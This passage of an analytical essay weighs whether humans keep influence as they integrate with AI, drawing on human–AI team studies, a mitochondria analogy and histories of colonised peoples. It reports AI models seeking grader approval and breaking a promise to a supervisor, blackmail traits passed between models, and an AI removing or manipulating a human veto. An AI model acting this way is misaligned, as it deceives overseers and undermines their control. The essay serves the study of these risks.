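The speed limit applies only to people who work inside the process. Shareholders set a company's direction once a year without slowing the thousands of decisions its staff make each day. Similarly, humans could set the goals, keep the right to refuse, and leave the work in between to AI. If humans did one ten-thousandth of the work, the process could still run up to ten thousand times faster than if they did all of it.

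They would then have to notice when something was wrong. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person checks 100 of them at random, a mistake that happens once has a 1% chance of being in the sample. A type of mistake that happens 100 times has a 63% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sampling is therefore fairly good at catching repeated mistakes but very bad at catching a single disastrous one. An AI could help by pointing out the decisions that matter most, but the person would then depend on its judgement of what matters.

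People can also review decisions while the work goes on and reverse the bad ones afterwards. This doesn't delay the work, but it fails when a decision can't be reversed.

niplav raises a more basic problem. An AI whose goals conflict with a person's has a strong reason to remove that person's power to overrule it. A veto therefore works only on an AI that is willing to accept one, and an AI like that would accept it from a keyboard. An implant might even weaken the veto. If the AI can write signals to the brain as well as read them, it can influence the person whose approval it needs. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that stimulators for depression already adjust mood-related circuits as they run, and sees no practical obstacle to using such devices for nudging people. Someone who felt confident about a plan might not be able to tell where the confidence came from. A device that could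 only read would avoid this danger, but Musk's tertiary layer has to send signals both ways.

### How human–AI teams have done

Chess players have tried working with machines for longer than almost anyone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, organised a match in which both sides could consult a computer, an arrangement later called a centaur team. At an open tournament in 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at getting useful analysis out of their machines. For some years, many people cited this result as evidence that humans would always have something to add.

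Chess programs have become much stronger since then. Correspondence players, who are allowed to use programs and have days to think about a move, still try to improve on the programs' suggestions. Nearly all games between the best correspondence players now end in draws. This may mean that human advice no longer helps, or that chess is a draw when both sides play this well and there is nothing left to add.

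In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams beat both when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, usually because people couldn't tell when to trust it. Teams also did relatively well at creating things, such as text or images, and badly at choosing between options. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems far weaker than today's.

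Two trials published in 2025 used language models. In one, Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians difficult cases and an AI that compared its own diagnosis with theirs. Clinicians scored 82 to 85% with the AI and 75% with the usual reference sources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores. The AI clearly helped the clinicians, but there is no sign that adding clinicians improved on the AI alone.

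Andrew Bean and colleagues had about 1,300 members of the public try to work out what was wrong in medical stories, some with a chatbot's help. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 35%, no better than people without one. Chatbot users often left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion. This result is the strongest support here for a closer link, because the difficulty was communication, and an interface that gave the AI everything the person knew might have solved it. But the result would then have been close to the AI's own score, and the person would mainly have supplied the symptoms.

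Working with AI can also make people worse at working alone. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else might explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, the doctors became more dependent on the AI while it was helping them.

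The strongest recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been among the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The human contribution was therefore largest at the start, in choosing a direction.

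The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line per second without sleeping would need 197 days to finish it. Lean's community certified it within a day because a computer did the checking. Michael Rubinstein reported in November 2026 that a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the release and that computer checks confirmed it too. So people may come to understand the proof later, and in mathematics they can wait. Alpöge's account describes a single success, and it can't show whether Claude would have found a workable approach without him. But it fits the wider pattern, in which people lose their role in carrying out the work before they lose their role in choosing what to do.

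### What happened to mitochondria

Phoenix chose the most successful merger in the history of life, the one that produced mitochondria. They descend from a bacterium that began living inside another single-celled organism, an archaeon, well over a billion years ago. Nearly every animal, plant and fungus now depends on them, and a person whose mitochondria stopped working would die within minutes. If being needed were enough for a partner to keep its influence, mitochondria should have kept a great deal.

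The free-living relatives of the bacterium that became the mitochondrion have several thousand genes. Human mitochondria use roughly 1,100 kinds of protein but carry the genes for only 13 of them. The genes for the rest are in the cell's nucleus, and many of those did not come from the bacterium. Still, mitochondria can no longer live or reproduce on their own, as that bacterium could.

The genes left in small steps:

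1. A mitochondrion breaks open, and some of its DNA ends up in the nucleus.
2. Occasionally the copy in the nucleus starts to work, and the cell sends the protein back to the mitochondria.
3. The mitochondria now have a gene they no longer need, so a mutation that destroys it does no harm.
4. Once the original has gone, only the nucleus can supply the protein.

Genes hardly ever move from the nucleus to the mitochondria. A cell has many mitochondria and can lose a few, but it usually has only one nucleus and dies if the nucleus breaks open. No single transfer to the nucleus harms the mitochondria, but each one makes them less able to live outside the cell. The Polish doctors' results suggest that something like the third step can happen to a human skill once a machine has a working copy of it.

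The remaining genes still give mitochondria some influence. In flowering plants, mitochondria have only a few dozen genes against tens of thousands in the nucleus, yet they can sometimes stop the plant from making pollen. Most of these plants pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production can spread if the plant then makes more seeds. This harms the nuclear genes, which are passed on through both. Such mitochondrial genes have appeared in many species, and in many of those the nucleus has evolved genes that restore the pollen.

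Cells can even lose the need for mitochondria. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla that has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them. It lives without oxygen and gets its energy in other ways, so the last essential job of its mitochondria was probably to make the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins contain. At some point its ancestors acquired bacterial genes that could do this job elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondria disappeared.

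Advocates of merging disagree about which partner humans would be. In Phoenix's version, people eat the AI, so humans are the host and AI becomes the mitochondrion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, compares the role human thinking may have in future to that of mitochondria. In the original merger, the host became dominant because genes collected in the nucleus, which then controlled what the whole cell made and when it divided. Size didn't determine which partner dominated, since the bacterium had a rich set of genes when it entered the host. By analogy, dominance in a merger with AI would depend on where skills, records and decisions collect, and at present they are moving from people to machines.

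### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that as humans and AI come to depend on each other more, natural selection could begin to act on the combination, and the two could become one individual in the evolutionary sense. They present this as a speculative possibility. Several times in the history of life, things that could reproduce alone have become parts of something larger that reproduces as a unit. Single cells became multicellular bodies, and a bacterium and its host became a new kind of cell.

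If such a merger happened, the interests of the parts would matter only as far as they affected the success of the whole. A human–AI combination that outcompeted others would spread, whether its human members were happy and influential or merely useful. Phoenix himself compares a failed merger to cancer, in which a cell stops acting as part of the body. The comparison should worry anyone who wants humans to keep a say, because humans who pursued their own plans would correspond to the cancerous cells, which the immune system tries to kill.

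Selection can act on combinations of humans and AI only if they differ, some do better than others, and new combinations resemble the old ones. For people with implants, the last condition is the hardest to meet, because a child doesn't inherit a parent's AI and may grow up with a completely different one. Companies meet it more easily because they can open a new branch with copies of an AI system and the procedures built around it. Selection may therefore act on companies long before it acts on augmented people, and a company can keep its AI when it replaces its staff.

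## How far these cases apply to humans and AI

The historical evidence so far comes from fewer than twenty peoples and populations, which may not be typical of contact between unequal lineages. Even if they are typical, the same patterns might not apply to AI, which humans build, train and copy.

### What so few cases can support

These cases aren't a random sample. The Cherokee, for example, are well known partly because they left a constitution, a newspaper and lawsuits. The cases also aren't independent. England or Britain was the dominant side, at least for a time, in six of them (the Great Lakes peoples, the Welsh, Māori, Tongans, Scots and the Indian princes), so those histories partly reflect one country's habits.

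Even if twelve independent cases, drawn at random, had all ended in a loss of influence, influence might still last in 22% of all such encounters. At that rate, twelve losses in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The real cases are better evidence of what can happen under particular conditions than of how often it happens. Barnett pointed to this gap between what happens "sometimes" and what happens "by default".

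Missing cases bias the evidence in more than one direction. Some peoples kept apart and died out before anyone wrote about them, so keeping apart looks safer than it was. Others merged so completely that nobody remembers them as a separate people, so some failures of integration are missed. Some successes are missed too, because a weak people that became an equal partner may no longer be counted as weak.

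### Epidemics in the Americas

Disease and the number of settlers can decide a people's fate whether or not it integrates. The Americas after 1492 are the extreme example. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and put the population in 1492 at about 60 million. They estimate that it had fallen by 90% a century later. A people that loses that many members will probably lose most of its influence too, even if it has good treaties.

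These figures are rough because epidemics often arrived before European explorers did, so no colonial census recorded the earlier population. The Spanish reached Mexico in 1519 but did not hold their first comprehensive census there until 1568. Scholars' estimates of Hispaniola's earlier population, based on the same friar's report, range from 60,000 to 8 million.

It is also unclear how many of the deaths were due to disease. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) describes two opposing explanations. According to the "Virgin Soil" hypothesis, Native Americans died in such numbers because their ancestors had never been exposed to diseases such as smallpox and measles. The alternative gives more weight to war, killing, famine, forced movement and falling birth rates, with disease as one cause among several. One smallpox epidemic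 killed about 70% of the Haida in Alaska. But smallpox kept killing Europeans even after many centuries of exposure, so inherited resistance can't be the whole explanation. Hunger and displacement also make infections deadlier, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

How well the American cases apply to AI depends on what caused most of the deaths. AI systems don't carry germs, so if disease was the main cause, these cases make contact with a stronger side look more dangerous than it would be without disease. If the main causes were war and displacement, the comparison is closer, because those happen when one side wants what the other has.

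*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Death rates fell over the period and, separately, with the time since a society's first peaceful contact. This might mean lasting ties eventually protect people, through acquired immunity or access to doctors.

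But some of the fall could have occurred because the hardest-hit societies were no longer there to study. For example, ten villages might meet outsiders in the same year. Five lose 60% of their people in the first epidemic and break up, and five lose 20% and carry on, so the average loss is 40%. If the surviving villages lose 20% again in the next epidemic, the average has halved even though they are no safer than before.

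### Humans start as the stronger side

Most weaker peoples met a dominant side that already existed and had its own plans, whereas humans are building the AI systems that could dominate them. Humans can decide which systems to make, what those systems may own, and whether to connect them to weapons or power stations. The Cherokee had no comparable control over how many settlers arrived in Georgia. This control is the main reason to expect humans to do better than the historical cases suggest.

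Humans who hand their farms, factories and armies to AI could lose the ability to manage without it, much as al-Salih came to depend on his mamluks. Most of the peoples in these cases did not face this danger. The Cherokee, for example, had fed and governed themselves before the United States existed. Humans also don't all make these decisions together. A few companies train the strongest models, and a limit that one of them accepts doesn't bind its competitors.

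Humans and machines also need different things. Scientific American points out that machines don't need oxygen or food, and that bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, some by living much as before and others by moving into animals' guts. Perhaps machines could mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. This favours group continuity, but bacteria have no say in what animals do, and machines on Earth would still compete with people for land and energy. The wetland villagers of the Rhine and Meuse also had a niche of their own, and may have lost it when farmers learned to use heavier soil.

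### Whether developers can choose an AI's aims

Weaker peoples have sometimes tried to influence how their conquerors thought. Chinese scholars tutored the sons of Qing emperors, for instance, though the princes also had Manchu and Mongol teachers. But no weaker people could train its conquerors from the start, as developers can train an AI. If developers could reliably give an AI an aim such as keeping humans in charge, most of the historical cases would be poor guides, because the stronger side would want the weaker one to keep its influence.

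Developers shape much of a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (usually automated) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to pursue what its developers intended, or it might learn to pursue the grader's approval. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which by watching the model.

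Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

1. They take two copies of the same model.
2. They train one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader rewards some feature and the company's leaders prefer its opposite.
3. They train the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
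4. They give both copies the same tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of showing the feature from the first copy's.

If the first copy shows the feature in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the company's leaders would have a negative gap. If the documents had only drawn attention to the feature, both copies would show it more often and the gap would stay near zero.

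Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run. On neutral matters of coding style, later versions generally followed the grader more than earlier ones. In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke the promise.

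| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. Someone who tested both only under that belief would have preferred the late version but learned little about how it would behave once the belief changed.

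These results come from one training run of one model family, without the safety training that companies add before release, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, which did not find the effect. Olmo may be different, but Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the method needs more adjustment.

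Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, including tests of deception and cheating. Training on health conversations alone improved its behaviour in other fields, and hostile prompts had less effect on it. This is good evidence that developers can improve behaviour well beyond the situations they train on, but weaker evidence about aims, since a model that pursued graders' approval might also do well on such tests.

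AI can now do some of this work itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. Existing tests could measure these faults, so the result may not extend to faults that nobody knows how to test for. Still, it makes the builders' advantage less secure. If AI systems increasingly decide how to train their successors, humans will need to be able to check that work to have the control that the historical peoples lacked.

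It would help to know why training produces some traits and not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework may eventually let developers predict a bad aim instead of discovering it after training. For now, developers can change what models do in many situations, but they can't reliably tell what a model would do if it believed nobody was grading it.

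### Months instead of generations

Human populations grow and change slowly. Ohio's settler population grew unusually fast, about thirteenfold in twenty years, because people moved there from elsewhere. A company with enough computer chips can run thousands of copies of a finished model without waiting for births or migration.

New models also arrive quickly. Jagadeesh and colleagues compare OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) with GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Thinking (April 2026). At two new models a year, fifty would appear in a human generation of 25 years. Scores for good traits improved substantially from o3 to GPT-5.5, so fast replacement also gives developers more chances to correct mistakes.

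The speed of AI progress mostly works against humans once AI is the stronger side. Scottish and English elites had generations to develop common interests, and the Muscogee reservation's legal status could lie dormant for 113 years and still matter to living people. An arrangement with AI might have only a few years to prove effective. If progress makes humans unnecessary much faster than settlement made Native peoples unnecessary in the Great Lakes country, a delay that would once have lasted fifty years might last five.

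Copying AI systems could also leave the weaker side with fewer allies. The Cherokee had sympathisers in Congress and among missionaries because Americans disagreed with one another, but copies of one AI system may disagree much less. That is very good for people if the system cares about them, because every copy will, but otherwise they may have no allies among the copies. Rival companies' systems could still differ, so humans have a reason not to let a single system do everything.

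### What could take the place of gene flow

Humans and AI can't interbreed, so lasting traits would have to pass between them some other way. Training AI models on human writing is the closest counterpart to gene flow, since later models learn from much the same texts as earlier ones.

Developers often train a new AI model on answers written by an older "teacher" model, which is even more like inheritance. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. These two traits came largely from the teacher. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of questions removed both traits, but leaving those questions out did not. A trait can therefore persist even when developers try to filter it out. Human traits, both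 good and bad, might be just as persistent in AI.

Influence also flows back to humans, who adopt phrases and ideas from AI writing. In Neves and Serva's model of equal exchange, each side's final share depended on its numbers. If AI wrote ten times as much as people did and the two bodies of writing mixed completely, the human share would be one-eleventh, or about 9%. But old texts don't die as gene carriers do, so developers can keep training on human writing for as long as they want, and people can choose what to read.

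Shared ownership gives the two sides a common interest, much as a marriage can join two families, but it doesn't pass on either side's traits. It can also be diluted. Someone who owns 10% of a company and buys none of the new shares when it issues 10% more each year will own about 1.5% after twenty years. The holding may still gain value, so the owner can grow richer while losing most of their share of the vote.

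Hybrid persons seem closest to the children of mixed couples, but children don't inherit a parent's implant, so each generation would have to merge again. A mind copied into software could pass on everything, though Torres would say it had already left the human group. So none of the three does everything that gene flow did, and even gene flow gave the Neanderthals no lasting influence.

### Human culture inside AI

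A model trained on billions of pages can imitate Welsh hymns, explain the Treaty of Waitangi and write in the style of a long-dead novelist. This is a far larger trace than the Neanderthals left, but it gives the people who wrote those pages no influence. A model can quote every argument against closing a hospital and still help to close it, and the people who made those arguments have no way to object.

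But unlike DNA, culture includes ideas about what people owe each other, which might help. An AI that had taken in those ideas and acted on them might protect humans because it thought it should, whereas a Neanderthal gene for thicker hair gave its carriers no reason to care about Neanderthals. How much this helps depends on whether the AI follows the norms it knows. The late version of o3 could work out that company leaders wanted honesty and still break its promise.

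*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) examines the flow from AI back to human culture. Memes here has its original sense of ideas and habits that spread by copying. Memetic capture happens when AI systems gradually take over how communities make, choose, pass on and argue about culture, until cultural change no longer serves people and they can't recognise that it doesn't. Sahoo describes three ways this could happen. AI may produce most stories, music and analysis. It may select what reaches people, as recommendation systems already do. And it may replace people as the friends, tutors and opponents with whom others form their views.

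Sahoo argues that in the past, a belief that harmed its holders tended to die out when their community failed, because it had no other way to spread. This protection was weak, but AI could remove it by spreading ideas without depending on healthy communities. AI writing also enters the training data for later models, so some patterns can circulate without anyone choosing them. Sahoo's example is "Sydney", the moody and manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News reports and posts about Sydney became training data, and users could later get other companies' models to behave similarly.

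Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment because people notice when they lose a job but may not notice when their own preferences change. Sahoo argues this without new data, and the claim is hard to test. People who say they like living with AI companions could be showing signs of capture or simply telling the truth. The examples suggest that people notice more than Sahoo allows. Sydney alarmed users almost at once, and Māori parents saw that their language was disappearing and opened preschools to save it. But those parents had older speakers to show them what they were losing, and a generation raised by AI tutors might have fewer such reminders.

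Sahoo therefore proposes an index that doesn't rely on anyone feeling a loss. It is a weighted average of the human share in producing culture, in selecting it and in social contact, plus a score for the diversity of what AI produces. For example, if people spend three hours a day with each other and one with AI, the social part is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. A falling index would be a useful warning, but it can't measure influence directly, since people might write every song themselves and still copy whatever AI had made fashionable. The diversity score compares AI's output with human culture, and Sahoo acknowledges that it would be misleading if human culture were becoming more uniform too.

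### AI as humanity's descendants

Some people would count a large trace as success. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and expected them to take over from us as children take over from their parents. Robin Hanson, who has defended a similar view, argues that our biological descendants would also differ greatly from us eventually, and that people who accept this should be slower to fear the same change in AI. On this view, the lineage continues in whatever inherits our knowledge and carries on our projects.

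The argument has some force against anyone who wants present human values to continue unchanged, because no generation has managed that. Parents also can't control what their grandchildren will care about.

But most people who worry about AI want their families to live well, their communities to continue and their own decisions to count, rather than for a trace of humanity to survive. Children usually grow up among the older generation, love some of its members, and take over as it retires and dies, whereas AI could take over from people who are still alive, including newborn children. Billions of distant descendants would be little comfort to a Neanderthal mother whose band was starving. Moravec and Hanson can reply that nobody need starve in a peaceful transition, but then the comfort comes from the welfare of the humans, and calling the AIs descendants adds nothing.

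### Which disagreements are about facts

A disagreement is about values if it would remain after both sides had agreed on what would happen. By this test, many arguments about integration are at least partly factual. Historians could in principle find out what share of the deaths in the Americas was due to disease. Experiments can show whether reward-seeking appears in other models, and whether training on good traits still works when a model's input suggests that nobody is checking. Whether AIs would keep respecting human property, and whether people would notice a slow change in their culture, are also questions of fact, though the answers may come too late to be useful.

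Barnett and Cotton-Barratt disagree about peaceful disempowerment partly because they disagree about a fact, how safe humans would be without power. But they could also disagree about values. Even if both were certain that humans would live in comfort for a million years and decide nothing important, Barnett might accept that outcome if treating AIs fairly required it, while someone else would call it a catastrophe. The histories of the Cherokee and the Scots cannot show which view is right.

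The disagreement over whether AI systems can be humanity's descendants is mostly about values, but it also involves a large factual question, whether these systems experience anything. If they were shown to experience nothing, many people who are content to see them as humanity's children might change their minds. Proof that they have rich inner lives would give everyone a reason to treat them well, but it might not persuade someone who wanted human grandchildren to accept them as descendants.
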